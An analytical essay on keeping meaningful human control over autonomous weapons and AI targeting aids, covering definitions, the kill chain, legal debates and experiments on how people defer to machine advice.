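# Human control over lethal and strategic decisions by autonomous systems

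## What it means for a machine to take a lethal or strategic decision

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The simplest ones are more than a century old. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that states had already agreed limits on sea mines that explode on contact by 1907. Warships have for decades carried defences that automatically fire on incoming missiles. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, lists other long-serving systems that can attack without a person triggering each shot, including the Patriot air-defence missile. The range of targets that sensors and software can recognise is newer, as is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets and advise commanders.

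Many governments, lawyers and campaigners want people to keep control of decisions to kill and decisions that could start or widen a war. The Standard's *'A moral red line'* reports that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in a joint statement that the world was dangerously close to letting machines target human beings on their own. The central dispute among governments, according to Outlook India (2026), is whether existing law and national safeguards are enough or whether autonomous targeting needs its own prohibitions.

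An attack involves a chain of smaller judgements, and software can take over some of them without taking over the whole decision to kill. This makes the demand for human control hard to state precisely.

### The steps of an attack

At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, during the US invasion of Iraq, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber turned towards the site, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a large crater there. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) uses the strike to introduce what the US military calls the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

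The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes six steps. Finding means detecting a possible target, usually because commanders have told sensor crews what to look for. Fixing means positively identifying it and locating it precisely enough to attack. Tracking keeps it in view, and if the sensors lose it, the staff may have to fix it or even find it again. People make the selection in the fourth step, which the doctrine calls "target". They choose the effect they want and the weapon to produce it, check the likely harm to civilians, check the attack against the law of war and the no-strike list, and obtain approval. This step can take longer than any other. Engaging means confirming that the target is hostile and passing the order to the weapon's operator. Assessing means determining whether the attack worked and whether to strike again.

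Software can now do at least part of the work at every step of targeting. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives examples. Some programs propose a person as a target when data on that person's daily movements resemble data on known suspects. An Israeli system reportedly tracks mobile phones and alerts its operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. A US company has advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition for a given building, and other tools estimate the damage after an attack.

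Some of these tasks matter more to human control than others. An officer can still refuse to attack a vehicle that software has found and tracked, but if software also selects and engages targets, no person decides whether to attack that particular vehicle. Even when people carry out every step, speed can reduce their opportunity to make that decision. According to the Air Force doctrine, selection and engagement may go ahead without a lengthy approval process when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it.

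### What makes a weapon autonomous

The ICRC uses those two steps to define autonomous weapons as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". "Engage" here means to apply force. The US Defense Department's definition is almost the same.

Designers or users give an autonomous weapon a target profile, a set of characteristics that its sensors can measure, such as the shape of a tank, the heat of an engine or the signal of a radar. Once someone activates the weapon, it compares what its sensors detect with the profile and strikes if they match. The person who activated it therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.

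Whether the machine then "decides" anything is partly a dispute over the word, which the ICRC has used in both senses. Its position paper says that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. But Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, told AFP that with weapons aimed at people, a machine process ultimately decides who lives and who dies (Head Topics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). The two statements are compatible. As Blanchard and Bruun describe it, people make a general decision in advance about a type of target, and the weapon turns it into a particular one during the attack. For example, an officer decides to destroy any enemy radar that comes on in a certain valley this afternoon. The weapon's sensors and software then determine which radar is struck and when, and therefore which people nearby are in danger.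 The machine takes a lethal decision only in the sense that it makes this particular selection.

Three kinds of system fall outside the definition, although news reports often confuse them with autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone has nobody on board, but a person flies it and, as *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) points out, controls its weapons at all times. A decision-support system is software that sorts information, forecasts what an enemy may do or recommends targets, and leaves the decision to a person. Its mistakes can kill, but only if someone believes the output and acts on it. The third kind is a weapon that uses software only to navigate or to stay locked on to a target that a person has already picked. A drone that steers by its own camera after jamming has cut its radio link belongs to this group if an operator chose and approved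 what it will hit.

A weapon does not need AI to meet the definition. A landmine meets it with a pressure plate or tripwire as its sensor and anything that disturbs that sensor as its target profile. Gisel says in the French text of the same interview, Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026), that whoever lays the mine cannot know whether a soldier or a civilian will set it off. A mine that a soldier detonates by remote command is different because a person picks the moment and the victim. Scharre and Horowitz compare the mine with a toaster. Both rely on a simple mechanical switch and run without a human once someone has set them, so they differ in their task and its risk, not in their sophistication.

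Scharre and Horowitz would object to a definition as wide as the ICRC's. They argued in 2015 that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because the worry has always been about future machines. They have a point, since a ban on everything the ICRC's definition covers would strip warships of their missile defences. But the ICRC doesn't ask for that; it wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. A narrower definition would probably have to separate weapons by how sophisticated they are, and Scharre and Horowitz concede that no clear boundary divides "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" machines. It seems easier to define the category widely and then argue about which weapons in it to forbid.

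### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and scholars often describe human control by where the person stands relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle of sensing, choosing and acting.

With a person in the loop, the machine performs its part of a task, then waits for human input. The Altius, a drone from the US arms company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself. An operator must then make the final decision to attack or abort, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

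When a person is on the loop, the machine acts unless someone stops it. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships at close range, works this way. According to the U.S. Navy, it autonomously searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them, which is almost the whole chain described above. Sailors supervise the system and can intervene, but they do not approve each shot because a fast missile leaves no time for that. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with similar human-supervised systems.

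When humans are out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is running. One example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that dates from the early 1990s. It is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it. Its operators choose the area and the kind of target, and its sensors determine which radar it attacks.

These labels describe a way of using a weapon at least as much as the weapon itself. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, while the chief executive describes one in the loop. The Patriot has a manual mode, in which an operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without one, so changing the setting moves the same launcher from one category to another. The label also depends on what the loop covers. *Principles into Practice*, a set of teaching materials on military ethics,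 uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that switches on its own radar near the end of its flight. A human is in the loop if the loop is the pilot's decision to launch, but out of it if the loop is the missile's final guidance to the target. The terms are useful shorthand but not agreed legal categories, and a promise to keep "a human in the loop" means little unless it is clear which step the human controls.

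### Strategic decisions

A strategic decision is one that could start, widen or end a war between states, above all a decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders rarely see events directly. They rely on warning systems and intelligence staff, choose among plans that others drew up earlier, and have only as much time as the warning leaves them. Software can affect the information, the plans or the time available, even if it never fires a weapon.

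Suppose that a forecasting program rates a neighbour's military exercise as probable cover for an invasion, and a government moves troops to the border in response. The neighbour's analysts see the movement as a threat and put their own forces on alert. By the time the two leaders decide what to do, each faces a real danger that a doubtful estimate helped to create, and the easy ways to avoid a conflict are gone. Planning software can narrow a choice even less visibly. If it ranks forty courses of action and the staff pass on the top three, the person who decides never sees the other thirty-seven.

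Blanchard and Bruun describe the same effect in targeting, where a program that ranks targets influences which ones its user sees and concentrates on. They add that strategic uses of AI, such as wargaming, may indirectly influence the goals a military sets, although they judged in mid-2025 that direct support for decisions at that level was probably still mostly an aspiration. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, strengthens this influence. So a rule that a human must give the final order is a real safeguard for a missile launcher, but it protects less in a crisis, when much of the deciding has happened earlier.

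Lethal decisions can also become strategic ones. A mistaken strike by an autonomous weapon on another state's warship, for example, could start a war that no government chose. The ICRC lists escalation among the dangers of such weapons.

### The law, and where states discuss it

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, covers every weapon, including those invented after it was written. Three of its duties recur throughout the debate.

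Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, never civilians or fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A civilian lorry, for instance, is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front and normally stops being one after dropping them off.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Levelling a block of flats full of residents to kill one sentry on its roof would break the rule.

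Precaution means doing everything feasible to check the target, to keep civilian harm low and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. For example, if a crew sees a crowded bus pull up beside its target and the expected harm has become excessive, it must hold fire if it still can.

The ICRC interprets these duties as falling on people, who cannot pass them to a machine. All three depend on circumstances that may change within seconds, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make the judgement for every possible strike before activating the weapon.

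IHL is binding, but it contains no general rule written for autonomous weapons. Much of the diplomatic argument is over whether to add one or rely on norms. A binding rule creates a legal duty, as a treaty does for the states that join it. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, which a pledge or declaration may express. Anyone who departs from a norm risks criticism and lost trust, but not legal liability.

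The main forum for that argument is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states meet in Geneva to restrict particular weapons. Its protocols cover mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. States first discussed autonomous weapons there in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) now drafts possible rules. The CCW works by consensus, so a proposal fails if one state objects. For example, CCW members restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, but the states that wanted to abolish anti-personnel mines did so in a separate treaty in 1997. A week-long CCW conference of more than 120 states ended in November 2026 without agreement on an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026).

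## What counts as human control

Most states in the Geneva talks accept that people must keep some control over the use of force. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, reported an emerging consensus on this point. States disagreed over how and when people should exercise that control.

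A government can promise human control over nearly any weapon, because people design it, set its limits and switch it on. Campaigners therefore added the word "meaningful", and lawyers, philosophers and military analysts have been trying since then to explain what the word adds.

### From a campaign phrase to a list of requirements

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group on weapons law. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 doctrine note from the same ministry. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small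 technical step", and would be entirely legal if the controlling system applied the law of war properly. A government could take that step and still keep the minister's promise, because a person would still set the limits of the mission, but Article 36 thought that level of control plainly insufficient.

Its own standard had three elements: information, action and accountability. The operator and the planners must know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon, and why a particular object has been proposed as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

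All this applied to "individual attacks". One attack might include several objects, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely look at the target and its surroundings. People soon dropped the words "individual attacks", and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that "meaningful human control" could then mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack.

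In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), to which some of Article 36's staff belonged, proposed a much stricter standard. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change since the attack was planned, time to deliberate about the target, and a means of quickly calling off the attack.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) argues that people in war have hardly ever had a perfect view of the target and the ability to recall a weapon after launch. Soldiers have fired without such a view since at least the catapult, and a rock cannot be recalled once thrown. A test that old and uncontroversial weapons fail cannot show what is new about autonomy, so Horowitz and Scharre started from the ways people already control weapons. For example, a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual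 range depends entirely on sensors and computers for information, and a computer then guides the missile, but the pilot still judges whether to fire. Horowitz and Scharre contrast this with a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, which involves a human but no meaningful control.

From such comparisons they drew three components:

1. Operators make conscious, informed decisions about using the weapon.
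2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre's first two requirements overlap heavily with Article 36's requirements for information and action, while their requirement about design and training is new. They treat accountability as a consequence of control, since people who decide knowingly can answer for what they did. They also drop the tie to individual attacks, leaving open whether control belongs with the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders an attack, or the people who design the weapon. This change matters more than any difference in wording, because an officer who releases a weapon over a whole province for a week has arguably made one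 informed decision.

Article 36 later moved partway towards them. Its new list of requirements, in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016), included predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, and accountability to a certain standard. But it also required timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time.

### Tracking and tracing

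These lists name what people need without explaining why having it amounts to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, looked for an explanation in John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobe may see every reason to go out and help an injured stranger but still be unable to leave the house, in which case the process doesn't respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon and the people around it as one such process and set two conditions.

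The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They define this with conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that a commander would hold fire if children were at the target. The system tracks that reason only if it would register children when they were there, would not register them when they weren't, and would change its behaviour accordingly. A system can give the right answer without meeting this condition. Their example is an image classifier that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies, but researchers found that it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A weapon that recognised tanks by something that usually accompanies tanks would have the same fault, and tests on a range might never reveal it.

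The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's weaknesses well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon because they had too little training. No single person meets the whole condition, so the system is outside meaningful human control even though nobody meant any harm.

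This account doesn't require anyone to decide close to the moment of attack, since people can exercise control through machines and over long intervals. It also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon on an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, and the attack is then that commander's crime. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that robots launching attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings would not meet the conditions, though they allowed that future systems might if militaries used them only for suitable operations.

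I don't think an inspector could use the account as a test, because someone must first decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. Two people who fully accept the account can still disagree about whether the same missile is under human control. The account is useful for showing where control can fail even when a human is present.

### Three kinds of control

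Boulanin and colleagues address how to exercise human control in practice. Their guiding requirement is that users be reasonably certain what effects the weapon will have where they use it, and exercise their own judgement and intent in each specific attack. They describe three kinds of measure that help to meet this requirement.

Limits on the weapon can cover the types of target it may attack, how narrowly its target profile is defined, where and when it operates, and the size of its warhead. They can also include a fail-safe, such as a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy itself or turn back if it leaves its area.

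People can also exercise control by limiting the environment in which a system operates. A navy can declare and enforce an exclusion zone to keep civilian ships out, and an army can put up fences and warning signs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about driverless cars, arguing that if a car can't cope safely with cyclists, planners can give it a separate lane.

Human supervision keeps a person "on the loop", meaning that they monitor the system and can intervene. They need a working link to the system, a display they can understand, and enough time and attention to act. Experiments on how well people supervise machines give reason to doubt that supervision alone is enough for human control.

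Boulanin and colleagues expect all three kinds of control to be necessary in most situations, with one made stricter where another is weak. For example, if missiles arrive too fast for a crew to follow, the limits on the weapon and its surroundings have to be tighter. For weapons aimed at people, they think human supervision or direct control will probably always be needed, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment, and fences and target profiles don't cover those cases.

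### A search box with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why limits on area count as control. A hypothetical weapon searches a fixed area for military lorries and attacks whatever matches its target profile. In this example, with invented numbers, the district contains 0.2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the weapon has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for a target. The expected number of wrongful attacks is the civilian vehicle density multiplied by the area searched and the chance of error.

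| Search box | Civilian vehicles expected inside | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square km | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 100 square km | 20 | 0.2 |

The commander should expect one wrongful attack in about 500 missions with the small box, and an average of one in five with the large one. Drawing the smaller box lets the commander reduce the danger a hundredfold, even though the weapon and its software are identical and nobody approves the strike in either case.

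The commander can also know more about what is in the smaller box. Someone who has just studied one square kilometre may have a fair idea of everything on it, so a decision about the box comes close to a decision about each object inside. Nobody can know a hundred square kilometres of farmland and villages that well.

The calculation leaves out a lot, most importantly time. Suppose the civilian vehicles in the small box all drive straight across it at 50 km/h. Each spends just over a minute inside, so about ten must enter every hour to keep the average at 0.2. Over two hours the weapon examines some twenty vehicles, and the expected number of wrongful attacks rises to about 0.2, the same as for the large box searched once. Limiting the area therefore does little to prevent wrongful attacks unless the duration is also limited. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper for the US Air Force's university,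 proposed judging meaningful human control by time, geography and "discernment", which roughly match the three factors that determine the result here.

The 1% figure is also too simple, because errors of this kind tend to repeat. If the software mistakes one local model of bus for a troop carrier, it may do so with every bus of that model, and an enemy can disguise vehicles to cause more errors. The calculation counts vehicles rather than the people in them, and it ignores bystanders next to a genuine target. It also omits the military gain from a larger box, which is more likely to contain something worth attacking. A judgement of proportionality has to weigh that gain against the expected harm to civilians.

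### Four cases

Under ICRAC's conditions, the crew of an automatic missile-defence gun such as the ship-mounted Phalanx lacks control, because the crew members cannot deliberate about each target. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that humans do control such a system, because they set its rules, choose when to activate it and can turn it off. In June 2013 a British government minister similarly told the Commons that a person always sets the parameters of such automatic modes (debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those parameters had to be, though it did not condemn the systems themselves.

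The case for control looks strong to me at sea, because few civilian objects fly at a warship at missile speed. It looks weaker where friendly aircraft use the same airspace. Horowitz and Scharre themselves cite the US Patriot batteries that shot down two coalition aircraft in 2003, killing the pilots.

Nobody who launches a loitering munition that hunts radars, such as the Harpy, knows which radar it will attack. Article 36 demands information on why a specific object is a target, so this falls short unless knowing the target profile is enough. A crew with good intelligence on the area could satisfy Horowitz and Scharre's components. Boulanin and colleagues accept that weapons aimed at objects might not need live supervision in some narrow circumstances, where the other limits make it certain enough that nobody protected by the law is at risk.

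The crew's control then depends on the size of the search area and the length of the flight. They have more control over a weapon that flies for twenty minutes over an air-defence site they have just studied than over one that flies for several hours along a populated coast. Airports and merchant ships also use radar, so the crew has to know how well the sensor distinguishes one signal from another. The weapon also falls short on tracking, because its sensor responds only to the radar's signal. If a school bus parked beside the radar, the commander would no longer want to attack, but the sensor would detect no change.

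An operator approves a drone's attack on a particular tank, but jamming then cuts the link and the drone finishes the attack alone. Because a person chose the tank moments earlier, the drone resembles a missile that nobody can recall after launch. Horowitz and Scharre count such missiles as controlled if trained operators understand how they behave. The drone does not meet ICRAC's requirement of a way to abort, however, and it is hard to reconcile with Moyes's "potential for timely intervention".

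The time between approval and impact matters more than the broken link. In five seconds little will change around the tank, but in ten minutes its crew might surrender or refugees might reach the spot. What the drone is programmed to do if it loses sight of the tank also matters. If it breaks off, the operator's choice still governs the attack. If it looks for another tank, it becomes an autonomous weapon in mid-flight, and perhaps nobody has set limits on the area it may search. Boulanin and colleagues advise planners to assume that an enemy will jam the link, and to rely on fail-safes and limits on targets rather than on the link.

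When software proposes targets and an officer approves them one after another, barely looking, a human is in the loop for every strike, but the arrangement fails almost every definition of human control. The officer acts without the information that Article 36 and Horowitz and Scharre both require, and is in much the same position as the person watching the light bulb. Article 36 (2015) told the British government that control must be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. Boulanin and colleagues say that systems used this way could in effect be autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems".

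The tracking condition might still be met if the software were good enough to respond to everything the officer ought to care about. The tracing condition would then require someone else, perhaps a commander or an engineer, who understood the system and accepted responsibility for its list; otherwise, the officer is mostly there to take the blame.

The human's place in the loop is therefore a poor guide to whether control is meaningful. A missile defence system that fires without anyone approving the shots has a better claim to be under meaningful control than a target list on which a person has approved every name.

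### Is the phrase too vague?

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) describes three imaginary states that define meaningful control differently. State X thinks a human must approve each action, state Y thinks a human must be able to veto it, and state Z thinks it is enough for a human to write the program. All three can sign the same declaration on meaningful human control. Lists of the elements of control are of limited help, because states can still disagree about what counts as "informed", "sufficient" or "proper".

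Crootof nonetheless defends the phrase. The law of war already bans weapons that are by nature indiscriminate or that cause unnecessary suffering. Both rules are clear in extreme cases but open to honest dispute in others, and states work out what they mean by applying them. For instance, when campaigners said that anti-personnel mines were inherently indiscriminate, the United States answered that mines which deactivate themselves are not. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) adds that other branches of law already use control as a threshold for liability. Article 36's *Evaluating human control* openly treats the term as a placeholder, which suggests that its inventors never considered it a finished rule.

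This seems to defend the phrase well as an opening for negotiations but less well as a rule on its own, since state Z could comply without changing anything. Crootof's proposal for a floor addresses a different danger, a definition that is too strict. Under her proposal, distinction, proportionality and precaution should come first, and no reading of "control" should leave soldiers and civilians worse off. If the law demanded constant awareness of the target area, a commander might have to replace a precise guided missile with a piloted bomber that does more damage.

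Others find the phrase redundant. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that existing law already requires commanders to gather information about a target, so requiring it again adds nothing. But the British doctrine note of 2011 is evidence against this, because its drafters knew the existing law and still concluded that an aircraft could lawfully attack relying on its own sensors, without anyone assessing the target.

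### Is control in the hands of one operator?

Ekelhof, a researcher who drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, argues that participants in the debate have looked for control in the wrong place. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, staff vet the target, estimate the harm to civilians and choose satellite-guided bombs. The pilot flies to the release area, never sees the compound, and presses a switch when the computer indicates the right moment. The pilot does not gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis at any point.

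Seen in isolation, this pilot is hard to tell from the person with the light bulb, yet the mission is routine. Ekelhof concludes that control belongs to the military organisation, which distributes it over many people and several stages of planning. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, also denies that meaningful human control is the only or the best way to describe the human role.

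The description of targeting is convincing, but the definitions can accommodate more of it than Ekelhof allows. Article 36's information requirement covered attack planners as well as operators from the beginning, and Horowitz and Scharre say that each person is responsible for the part of the work they performed. The word "distributed" also tends to obscure a difference between the F-16 and an autonomous weapon. The planners in Ekelhof's example examined one compound and fixed its coordinates, whereas no one planning an autonomous attack considers the particular lorry that the weapon will hit. For this reason Boulanin and colleagues insist that human involvement at earlier stages can't replace control at the point of use. Dividing the work among several people also makes tracing harder, because each may assume that someone else understands the weapon.

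### Does judgment require manual control?

The US government has long preferred the term "judgment" to "control". *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the Geneva talks, identified the key issue as ensuring that machines do what commanders and operators intend. It called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the same standard as in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

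A guided weapon that nobody steers may do exactly what its user wanted, and even complete manual control does not guarantee that result, since a gunner firing by hand through smoke may still hit the wrong house. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, resists definitions that would forbid any fully autonomous use, and argues that such systems can extend a person's will without replacing it.

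However, it largely fails as an objection to meaningful human control. A co-author of one of Article 36's briefings, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, replies that the idea never required physical control of the weapon, and that human control includes the processes and doctrines people use to manage war. None of Article 36's three original elements mentions steering or aiming.

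How specific the judgment has to be is still in dispute. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" partly because, as Moyes explained, the meaning of "appropriate" varies with the context. Under the American wording, a commander who orders a weapon to destroy any tank it finds in a district this week may have exercised an appropriate level of judgment, if the circumstances justify the order. Under Article 36's wording, the commander would have to judge again whenever a new attack required reassessing the target and its surroundings.

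## Whether people who approve a machine's targets are in control of them

A person who must approve every target that software proposes can stop a wrongful attack. The approval amounts to control only if the reviewer would notice a wrong target and refuse it. Experiments and wartime cases suggest that reviewers often fail to do so. How often they fail depends heavily on what they can check and how much time they have.

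### How approval fails

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. People make errors of commission when they act on a machine's wrong advice, such as approving an attack on a bus that software has labelled a troop carrier. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. More accurate software does not prevent these errors. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more of them when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

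Time pressure makes it harder to check a machine's recommendations. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes an imagined commander who has ninety seconds to decide on a recommendation from an ally's model, including thirty seconds for the legal officer's advice. The ally's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. In ninety seconds, the commander can approve or reject the recommendation but cannot review the staff's work.

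Reviewers may also lack information they need, because software that ranks or filters options can keep some options off the screen. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software ranks highest.

People who work with a machine for long enough may lose the skill to correct it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it, and extended the bias to ambiguous items. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry that soldiers who leave ethical judgements to software may get worse at making them, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Nobody seems to have measured this in soldiers.

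Finally, the approver may take the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". The operator of an automated system can protect the system and its makers by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. A US defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". The chain of command matters because commanders set the pace and staffing that determine whether an operator can review anything.

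### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by their features, then had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random. Participants could change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

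People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after hearing from the AI. Their estimated probability of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance on the AI, not error.

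In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could confirm the answer by checking the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. The estimates for only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

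Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust was the more common fault. The 45% figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The cadets did five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes roughly 520 trials with advice, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it may therefore have counted as rejecting correct advice.

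People deferred far more in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot described itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

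When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67% of the time. Their accuracy in those trials fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment. In the second, it fell from 65% to 41%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. It made little difference whether the robot looked human. People who reversed had been less sure of their first answer than people who kept theirs.

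These results probably differ from the West Point figures largely because of what participants could check. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. An Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, is consistent with this. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked people whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on screen. In simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels had no significant effect.

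A machine can influence people's moral judgements as well as their identifications. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48% changed their choice, and the robot was about as persuasive (49%) as the human (48%). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study shows that the advice influenced cadets but does not show that it misled them. Still, cadets who changed their choice twice in one session do not seem to have held a firm view of their own.

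The largest study of whether military personnel defer to software is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, it used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, and complains that legal scholars repeat the idea so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. The complaint is fair, but the experiments compared two sources of advice, and someone can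 trust software less than a colleague and still fail to spot the software's mistakes.

### What a simulated target can show

Because the researchers varied the advice at random, these experiments can show that the advice itself changed people's answers. They can't be used to estimate how often a real targeting staff would fail. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble military procedure and was not particularly stressful. In all of these experiments, the participants' decisions could not kill anyone, and no superior was waiting for a list of targets.

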